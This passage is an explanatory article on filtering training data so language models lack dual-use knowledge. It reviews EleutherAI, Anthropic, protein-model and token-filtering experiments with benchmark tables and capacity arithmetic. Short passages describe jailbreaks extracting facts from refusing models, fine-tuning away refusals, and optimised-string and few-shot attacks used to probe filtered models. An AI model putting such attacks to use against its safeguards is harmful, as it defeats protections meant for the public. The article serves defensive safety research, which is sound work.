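# Limiting what a language model knows by filtering its training data and letting it look things up

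## What it means for a model to know something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It gets most of its factual knowledge from the text its developer trains it on, so a developer who wants a model to lack some body of knowledge can leave it out of the training text, which is usually called data filtering. The developer can still keep the omitted facts in a database or a collection of documents that the model consults while it works. Much of the interest in this approach comes from concern about dual-use knowledge, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm, as some knowledge in virology and computer security can.

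### Training, weights and context

A model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. These weights are numbers, usually billions of them, and after training the model contains no separate copy of the text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, under a computing contract of $476,000.

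Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. It also changes the weights but costs far less than the original training, and developers use it to make a model follow instructions or decline certain requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training techniques, which include fine-tuning.

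The context is the text a model takes as input when it is used: the user's question, any accompanying documents, search results, and the model's own answer so far. It influences the output without changing the weights.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them screen the model's inputs and outputs. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. The publisher cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them.

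### Stored facts, supplied facts and reasoning

A model can know something in two senses. Stored knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. Supplied knowledge is what it has in its context, from the user, a search or a database. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models both a closed-book exam, which tests stored knowledge, and an open-book exam, which mostly tests how well a model uses supplied knowledge.

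A language model can use a stored fact to answer questions, not just repeat the sentences it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on biographies of invented people and then asking them questions, such as one about a person's birthday. No particular weight holds the birthday in readable form, which is why, according to Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) in *KARLA*, developers find it hard to inspect or correct single facts in a model.

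A correct answer does not prove that the model had stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 to the power of 100, which has 31 digits. A model that can multiply may produce this number without having seen it in training. It cannot calculate the year a university opened, so unless it has stored the year, it must guess or look it up. Filtering a fact out of the training text therefore works only if the model cannot reconstruct the fact from what remains.

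Li (2026) presents evidence in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that factual knowledge and reasoning skill change differently as models improve. Li tested models on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, excluding any whose answers a model could compute or infer. Across 93 open-weight models, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones after Li controlled for size. By contrast, progressively smaller models have become able to reason and follow instructions well. If this is right, a small model can reason well and still lack the capacity to store obscure facts. The work is a single-author preprint from a company. Because Li chose questions whose answers could not be inferred, the results are also weak evidence about technical subjects, which mix arbitrary details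 with general principles.

### Four models and one question

Suppose we ask four models a harmless question: on what date did the Teton Dam in Idaho collapse? The answer is 5 June 1976, and no model could work it out by reasoning alone.

An informed model met the date often enough in pretraining, and gives it.

A refusing model was trained on text containing the date just as often, but its developer then fine-tuned it to decline questions about dams, so it replies that it cannot help. The date is still in the weights, and a user who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") may be able to extract it. If the weights are open, a user can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model.

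An unlearned model also saw the date in training, but its developer then applied unlearning, the general name for methods that change a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model until text about the unwanted subject produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before. The model now gives a wrong date or gibberish. These answers do not show whether the date is gone from the weights or only hard to reach. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a warning from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath.

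A model is ignorant of a date if its developer removed every document that mentions the date before pretraining. When asked for the date, the model guesses or replies that it does not know. Rewording the question does not help, because the date is not stored in the weights.

An observer can't tell from a single reply which of these models produced it. A wrong date could come from the unlearned model or the ignorant one, and a developer can train any model to say "I don't know". Further prompts reveal the differences. If an encyclopedia article about the dam is added to the context, the ignorant model will read off the date, while the refusing model will still decline. Circuit breaking also interferes with a model's use of its context. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with this treatment often failed biology questions even when the passage containing the answer was in the context.

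### Why a developer would want ignorance

Users have become good at getting models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, but making a model willing to comply does not give it knowledge it lacks. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI presenting the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that a model without the knowledge to build a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot screen requests on its own server. It assumes that the ignorance is real and that nobody gives the model the missing facts, and both assumptions have to hold up in experiments.

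Developers have other motives for keeping facts out of the weights. A model cannot disclose private details about a person, or reproduce a copyrighted novel, if it never trained on them. Facts in a database are also easier to correct. In the system that Crespin and colleagues built, an edit to the database takes effect immediately, without retraining. Readers can also trace a statement back to the database entry it came from. Finally, a model that looks facts up can be smaller, though how much smaller depends on how much room facts take up in the weights.

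### How much a model can store

Information theory measures facts in bits. Picking out one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. In the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, each person has one of 200 birth cities, which takes about 7.6 bits to specify, and one of 67,200 birth dates, which takes about 16. The city where a person works adds no bits, because the employer determines it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test, calculates a total of about 47.6 bits per person, excluding names.

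Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on such biographies, for as many as 20 million people. From each model's accuracy they worked out the smallest number of bits it must have stored, and divided by its number of weights. With enough training the result settled at about 2 bits per parameter, across sizes, depths and kinds of data. For a model of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used, the sum is short:

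6.9 billion parameters × 2 bits = 13.8 billion bits

13.8 billion bits ÷ 8 = about 1.7 billion bytes, or 1.7 gigabytes

At the common precision of 16 bits each, the weights fill a file eight times as large as the 1.7 gigabytes of facts the model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, or roughly 1.7 gigabytes, exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. If a dangerous specialty consisted of a million facts at 50 bits each, it would take up less than half of one percent of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's capacity, so a developer cannot count on such a model being too small to hold it.

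The figure applies to favourable conditions, in which each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. At 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful one, and showed each useful fact 100 times, capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages reduced the drop to a factor of 2. A model trained on ordinary web pages therefore probably stores less per parameter than the figure. The results also suggest that a few stray mentions that slip past a filter may leave little trace, but the experiments measured total capacity, not how often a model must see a particular fact to retain it.

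Other experiments give different constants. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter when they trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. At that rate, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could store 3.1 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models that had to memorise random labels. The constant evidently depends on what the model has to store and how the stored information is counted, so "about 2 bits" is best taken as an order of magnitude.

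Researchers now dispute whether a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly, with careful tuning and up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width they needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they conclude that earlier work underestimated capacity because it trained too briefly and tuned too little. But their models were tiny, and the largest set held only 49,920 facts. Their parameter count also leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each entry in the model's vocabulary, and in their design that table grew with the number of facts. Random facts cannot be compressed, so the table likely holds much of the extra information. The result is a reason to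 distrust exact capacity figures, but it does not establish the capacity of a model of ordinary size.

### How researchers measure ignorance

The standard way to measure what a model knows is a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so researchers take a score near 25% as a sign that the model doesn't know the material.

The usual test of what a model knows about the target domain, the subject its developer wants it not to know, is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. The questions are proxies because they cover precursors, neighbours and components of truly dangerous facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that a public collection of the dangerous facts themselves would help attackers. One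 question, for example, is about ordinary virology, namely what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate.

The usual test for the retained domain, meaning everything the model should still know, is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its questions from free online sources, and the roughly 14,000 test items cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A lower MMLU score after filtering or unlearning suggests collateral damage. O'Brien and colleagues report separate scores for the 53 subjects with no biology in them and for high-school and college biology, which is harmless but so close to the filtered material that an imprecise filter would be most likely to damage it. Reasoning and test-taking skill must contribute to MMLU scores along with stored facts, since according to Li, small recent models have matched much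 larger old ones on it.

A high score can mislead because the options give the answer away. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. (In the influenza question the longest option is the right one.) They then showed three other models the options without the questions, and these scored between 50% and 55%. Removing the 405 questions that all three models got right this way left a "robust" set of 868. O'Brien and colleagues also built a version that never shows the options together. The model receives the question, the researchers compute the probability it assigns to each answer separately, and the most probable answer counts as its choice. The effect on their ordinary, unfiltered model was large.

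| Version of the biology test | Score of the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| The 405 questions that models guessed from the options | 73.33% |
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.20% |
| Options never displayed together | 36.34% |

A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained without the relevant documents still got 49% on the 405 guessable questions and about 35% on the 868 robust ones. Blind guessing on the robust questions would stay within three points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty, so 35% is more than luck. It could reflect leftover knowledge of the domain, general biology, or shortcuts that the three models missed, but the score alone doesn't show which. A high score also doesn't show that a model is dangerous because, as *The WMDP Benchmark* points out, the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires.

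A low score can also misrepresent what a model knows. A model may refuse to answer questions whose answers it has stored, and Li found that refusals can lower measured factual knowledge by tens of percentage points. A filter might also remove exam-like pages, leaving a model that knows the subject but handles the format badly. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust set and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

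The remaining problem is harder to rule out, because a test measures only knowledge of the facts it covers. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's keywords from a collection of papers that includes the ones behind the WMDP questions. A low WMDP score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed what the test covers, but weaker evidence that it removed a dangerous fact that appears in some other paper, in words that were not on the list.

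## Removing documents before training

To keep a model from learning a particular date, a developer can search the training text for it and delete every document the search finds. No such search term exists for a whole field of knowledge. Technical papers on viruses, for example, share vocabulary with hospital leaflets and news reports. A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so the developer needs a program to decide which ones belong to the field. That program will delete some documents it should keep and miss some it should delete.

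### From a definition to a filtered model

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about how dams fail. The developer must first decide which documents to remove, and the boundary is hard to draw. An engineering report on the Teton Dam clearly belongs in that set. But a newspaper article about families who lost their homes may give the cause in one sentence, and a textbook chapter on how water moves through soil may explain the cause without mentioning dams.

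Once the domain is defined, experts label a sample of documents as inside or outside it. A large language model can also label them from written instructions, which is cheaper. The developer then uses the sample to train a classifier, usually a small language model, that scores how likely a document is to belong to the domain. A blocklist is a cruder method that needs no training. It flags any document that contains enough of the words on a list.

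Next the developer chooses a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. If scores run from 0 to 1, a filter with a threshold of 0.9 probably keeps the textbook chapter. With a threshold of 0.01, it removes even documents that only faintly resemble the target, probably including the newspaper article.

Filtering shrinks the training set and changes its mix of subjects. The developer usually adds other text to replace what was removed, then trains a model from scratch. To measure the filter's effect, researchers also train a model on the unfiltered data, with the same design, settings and number of training tokens. Differences between the two models then come from the data or from chance variation between training runs, which researchers can't estimate from a single pair of models.

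### Precision, recall and rare documents

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Both are needed to judge a filter, since one that deletes the entire training set has perfect recall but low precision.

In a hypothetical training set of 100 million documents, 1% are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

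| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950,000 | 4,950,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 94,050,000 |

The classifier's recall is 95%, but its precision is 16%, because only 950,000 of the 5.9 million documents it removes are hazardous. About five of every six removed documents are harmless. The classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of document, but there are so many harmless ones that the 5% it misclassifies outnumber all the hazardous documents by almost five to one. If half the documents had been hazardous, the same classifier would have had a precision of 95%.

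A higher threshold would keep more of the harmless documents but let through more than 50,000 hazardous ones. Judging by Allen-Zhu and Li's results, the model might learn little from those 50,000 if they are spread over a very large number of facts, but if they all repeat the same few hundred facts, it may learn those well.

Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low:

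F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score depends on the mix of documents in the test. The hypothetical filter scores 0.95 on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, but 0.28 on the training set above. A high published F1 score is weak evidence that a filter works well unless the test contains similar kinds of documents to the training data, in similar proportions.

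### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Several AI companies had said that they filter training data for safety. None had described how they did it, how much they removed or what effect it had, according to an August 2025 blog post by O'Brien and colleagues summarising their own work. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports all three for filtering aimed at the biology covered by the WMDP test. The test's makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on that biology and 66,360 on general biology, so the researchers had expert labels to start from.

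The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter was a blocklist. To build it, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then check each term for relevance to biological risk. They discarded terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Many are names of viruses, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", which are common across the life sciences. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of the terms. Looking up words takes little compute, and more than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further checks.

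The second stage was a classifier, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, which is a small language model suited to sorting text. They trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them from the target domain. Because the web holds lectures, exam questions and news as well as scientific papers, they had a Llama model rewrite papers in those forms. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. The classifier reads a long document in pieces, and one piece scoring above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document.

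The threshold was 0.0105, so a flagged document stayed only if the classifier gave every piece of it a probability of about 1% or less. O'Brien and colleagues chose this value because they preferred to remove too much. It removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

The models first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a second phase, called annealing, they trained on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included extra science in this phase so that the unfiltered model would learn enough of the target domain for a filter to make a difference.

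Their "strong filter" used the blocklist alone in both phases. It removed about 35 million (8.42%) of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their "weak filter" treated the pretraining documents the same way but sent flagged annealing documents on to the classifier, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. They also tried the classifier in both phases. That version used the most computation, adding 0.83% to the amount needed for training. About half of the increase came from generating synthetic documents to train the classifier.

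The first two columns of scores in the table give results on the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, and the last column gives the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Filter | Robust questions | Options never displayed together | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
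| Weak (classifier in annealing) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

When the options were hidden, every filtered model scored within the range expected from guessing. On the robust questions, all of them still scored about ten points above chance. The scores don't support a ranking of the filters, because O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model per filter and reported two scores 0.7 points apart, one of them 34.68%, for the strong filter's model on the same robust questions.

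Filtering did little harm to other knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. With the weak filter, the average on the general tests rose by 1.8 points, but this is weak evidence that filtering helped, because nearly all of the rise came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.08% on LAMBADA and the weakly filtered model scored 54.05%. Another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model's score as 51.87%, which would shrink the gap to about two points.

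O'Brien and colleagues also used prompts to look for knowledge that ordinary questions might miss. In one attack they put 16 solved questions before the real one. In another they added a string of characters that a search procedure had optimised to produce right answers. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had undergone circuit breaking. The filtered models resisted the optimised string better on average, but they were less resistant to the solved questions. They were especially resistant when they weren't shown the answer options.

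These results call for caution mainly because the unfiltered twin also scored fairly low. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full biology test. On the robust questions it scored about 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.63%. A developer who trains on ten times as much text with the same filter also trains on about ten times as many documents that the filter missed. It is an open question whether the filtered model would still score low after that.

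### What the filter took by mistake

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added the web pages that Llama had labelled, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%.

The 98% recall was measured on papers from the same collection that supplied the blocklist's terms, so it does not measure how often the blocklist misses web pages that explain the same biology in other words. The labelled web pages cannot be used to measure this either, because they all came from pages the blocklist had already flagged.

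The precision figures probably also overstate how precise the blocklist is, because more than a third of the test documents belonged to the target domain, and the share on the web must be far lower. If the classifier is roughly right at a threshold of 0.5, about 0.94% of the pretraining documents were on target while the blocklist removed 8.42%, so its precision was about one in nine. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data, since labelling enough of it would have been a large task, but they accept that the false alarm rate was likely high.

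O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data. Most of the sampled documents were scientific papers, many of them in biomedicine and public health. The samples also include a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting C# code, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that the classifier misjudges translation exercises because it was trained only on English.

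In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say that removing about a tenth of the training data did so little harm that they now consider removing too little a more common problem than removing too much. That seems right for the abilities they tested. But a model could lose most of the web's information about the economics of the pandemic, for example, and still get almost the same scores on all four general tests. Nobody has measured that kind of loss in these models.

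### Why they replaced what they removed

If most of the documents a filter removes are scientific papers, the model learns less science in general. If it then does badly on WMDP, it may lack the target facts, or it may be worse at biology overall because it trained on less of it. A developer wants to keep the target facts out of the model without making it worse at the rest of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through their remaining text slightly more than once. For the weak filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that contained blocklist terms but that the classifier had cleared. These replacements share vocabulary with the target material but are harmless if the classifier is right, and many are presumably about ordinary biology and medicine. They kept the share of scientific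 text about the same, which makes a general shortage of science a less likely explanation for the low WMDP scores.

The weak filter may also have protected useful knowledge. The strongly and weakly filtered models had the same pretraining data, so the 1.6-point gap between them on MMLU must come from the annealing phase or from chance. The gap is consistent with the idea that harmless science near the boundary is worth keeping. But the weak filter both removed less and replaced what it removed, and no experiment in the paper separates the two effects.

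### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their target domain was broader, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding the documents to remove.

| Method | How it flags a document |
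|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, scores the document |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, applies written rules about what counts as harmful |
| Fine-tuned "canary" | A model fine-tuned on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
| Prompted "canary" | The same comparison, but the harmful examples are in the model's context |
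| FastText | A very cheap classifier looks at single words and pairs of words |
| Named entities | A text search measures how densely the document mentions items on a list of harmful names |

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire training set would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier, either alone or combined with one of two other methods.

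They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one filtered and one not. To give both the same number of documents, they built the filtered set from a larger initial pool. They scored each filtered model on multiple-choice tests relative to its twin, after subtracting what guessing would earn:

score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than chance. For prose and computer code, the score is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a 1% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.99.

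Different thresholds gave different trade-offs, and the harmless subject most at risk from aggressive filtering was natural science. At a threshold of 0.939 accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure, and none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction:

33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance without filtering

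30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance with filtering

5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, so a third of the advantage over guessing is gone

The calculation is fair because a model with no knowledge would still earn the chance score by guessing. But the score fell by only 2.9 points, or about three questions in a hundred. If we assume that each model knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. The filter therefore removed about a third of what was already a small amount of knowledge.

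Chen and colleagues found that adding the prompted classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one made the filter worse, even though the prompted classifier had the best F1 score. Filtering with both classifiers slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the classifier test, and that harmfulness in this field is hard to put into written rules but easier to learn from labelled examples.

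Both explanations are plausible, and the rarity of hazardous documents supports the first. The test documents were model-written answers to exam questions, which look little like web pages. Nearly everything in a real training set is harmless, and small differences in how often a classifier errs on unusual pages, harmless or hazardous, can matter more than a gap of 0.02 in F1. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the second step reviews only the documents that the first step flagged. If the second step worked that way here, it could only return documents to the training set, and an overly lenient reviewer would return hazardous ones. That would explain why the filter was weaker, but not why the score was higher than with no filter at all, which may just be noise.

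### Why the two results look so different

O'Brien and colleagues report scores near chance, while Chen and colleagues report a drop of three points. Applying Chen and colleagues' formula to both sets of results removes part of the difference.

| Experiment and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter, all biology questions | 52.79% | 41.16% | 42% |
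| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter, robust questions | 42.97% | 33.99% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter, options never displayed together | 36.34% | 26.77% | 84% |

On the ordinary multiple-choice format, the weak filter removed 42% of the above-chance score, somewhat more than the 33% Chen and colleagues found with the same format. The loss is nearly total only when the model cannot compare the options. Part of the above-chance score on the ordinary format comes from test-taking tricks, which a biology filter will not remove. Chen and colleagues did not screen out guessable questions, so their 33% may understate how much knowledge their filter removed.

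The unfiltered models also differed, with Anthropic's scoring 8.7 points above chance and EleutherAI's almost 28. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately added extra science to the EleutherAI models' training data. A filter cannot remove knowledge that a model would not have learned anyway, so Anthropic's filter had less to remove.

The filters also had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues accepted millions of false alarms to catch nearly everything, and they built their filter from the collection of papers behind the test questions. Chen and colleagues based their classifier on a general description of harmful content and chose a threshold at which the harmless tests showed no significant loss. Chen and colleagues' filter is probably closer to what a company would use in a commercial model. They confirmed by hand that a sample of documents had been correctly flagged, which suggests the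 filter was precise. But their post doesn't give the share of training data removed, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the filter was.

### Later experiments

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment, but researchers have filtered other subjects out of other models' training data. One of the cleanest tests is in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes the UK AI Security Institute. Protein language models train on amino-acid sequences instead of sentences. Their data is easier to filter because a public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins without training a classifier to recognise them.

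The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the error in predicting viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats, the unit of prediction error, while the error on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. Filtering did more damage in larger models. On a second task, predicting how mutations affect a protein, the correlation score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. The larger filtered models still improved even though every known viral protein had been removed, presumably because viral and other proteins have much in common, so a better classifier would not prevent this.

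Most of the loss in predictive performance was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had predicted best. Filtering also had the most effect on Anthropic's model where the unfiltered version had performed best.

It is less clear whether filtering also has more effect in larger language models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found it does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found no clear trend after filtering medical text from the training data of four models with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters. It measured how improbable the correct answers to medical questions were under each model. On this scale, the filtered models did worse than their unfiltered counterparts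 by 1.24 to 1.39, and the gap did not rise steadily with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi's results also show that filtering can harm knowledge meant to be kept, an effect that may not have been visible in the biology experiment. They removed the documents with the highest medical scores until a fifth of all training tokens was gone. General knowledge barely changed, but the filtered models got worse on biology questions, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, by 0.30 to 0.49, roughly a quarter to a third of the damage to medicine. Some of this loss may be unavoidable because the two subjects overlap. Some of it comes from deleting whole documents when only a few paragraphs are medical, which filtering by token is meant to avoid.

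## Removing or rewriting passages within documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole pages, so when a page is only partly about the target domain, the filter either deletes harmless text or keeps hazardous text. Such pages are common. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured the share of medical tokens in documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, another 40% had some but were at most a tenth medical, and the remaining 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged just 18% of documents as medical, so it missed at least half of those that were more than a tenth medical. About half the tokens in the documents it did flag were not medical.

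A model can learn from even short passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, a few of which quoted some French. Its developers could still get basic French out of it. If a developer could remove single phrases, the model might learn less about the target domain and lose less of everything else.

### Loss masking and removal

Suppose a travel diary contains the sentence "Anna took ibuprofen for her fever and felt cooler by evening", and a classifier labels the four words "ibuprofen for her fever" as medical. We can treat each word as one token. In ordinary training, the model learns that "fever" is a likely word after "Anna took ibuprofen for her", which is a small piece of medical knowledge.

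Training works by reducing the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Token filtering multiplies each token's contribution by a factor *m*:

loss = − Σ *m* × log(probability of the token, given the tokens before it)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the text. In ordinary training *m* is always 1. In token filtering *m* is 0 for every token labelled medical, so the model's predictions at those positions have no effect on its weights.

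Rathi and Radford tested two versions. Loss masking only sets *m* to 0 for the labelled tokens. Removal also replaces each labelled token with a placeholder, which keeps the original token out of the model's input.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Anna took ibuprofen for her fever and felt cooler by evening | Every word |
| Loss masking | Anna took ibuprofen for her fever and felt cooler by evening | "Anna took" and "and felt cooler by evening" |
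| Removal | Anna took ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ and felt cooler by evening | "Anna took" and "and felt cooler by evening" |
| Document filtering | Nothing, if the filter flags the diary | Nothing |

The drawback of loss masking shows up at the word "cooler". The classifier did not label it, so the model learns to predict it with "ibuprofen" and "fever" in view, and may pick up some of what ibuprofen does. Removal prevents this. But the model must now predict "cooler" from a sentence with a hole in it, which is worse practice at reading ordinary English. Loss masking keeps the context coherent at the risk of teaching some medicine indirectly, and removal gives up some coherence to avoid that risk. (Loss masking has other uses too, such as training a model to look facts up instead of memorising them.)

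### Medicine as a test case

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the target domain because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, even without a filter. They wanted to keep knowledge of biology, a nearby subject. They defined medicine mostly by what medical exams cover, so it included virology and human physiology but not epidemiology, psychiatry or childcare. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with no filter, a document filter, loss masking or removal.

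They first compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, at levels of strictness that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers. When both methods raised the loss on medical papers by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised the loss on biology papers less. This comparison is fairer than one between two single filters, since making any filter stricter can raise the loss on medical papers.

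Glarou and Jaggi later compared a token filter with their document filter. The document filter removed 20% of tokens, and the token filter hid 15%, except in the largest model, where it hid 20%. The table shows the rise in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Biology, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, token removal |
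|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token removal did about twice as much damage to both medicine and biology as the document filter did. The ratio between the two kinds of damage is nearly the same for both methods at every model size. In the largest models, for example, it is 2.9 for the document filter and 3.0 for token removal. At these settings, token removal was clearly stronger but hardly more selective, which suggests that its advantage in precision is less certain than its advantage in strength. Rathi and Radford could still be right that it is more precise, because a document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine might have damaged biology far more, and Glarou and Jaggi did not report results for such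 a filter.

### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss of 2 or 3 is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford convert losses into amounts of computation. They take a filtered model and note its loss on medical text. They then estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the ratio between the two:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

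If a filtered model took 1,000 units of compute to train and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text with 10, the slowdown is 100-fold. The filtered model performs like a much smaller model, but only in medicine.

For the models of 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, and the square root of 7,000 is about 84:

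1.8 billion ÷ 5.5 = about 330 million parameters

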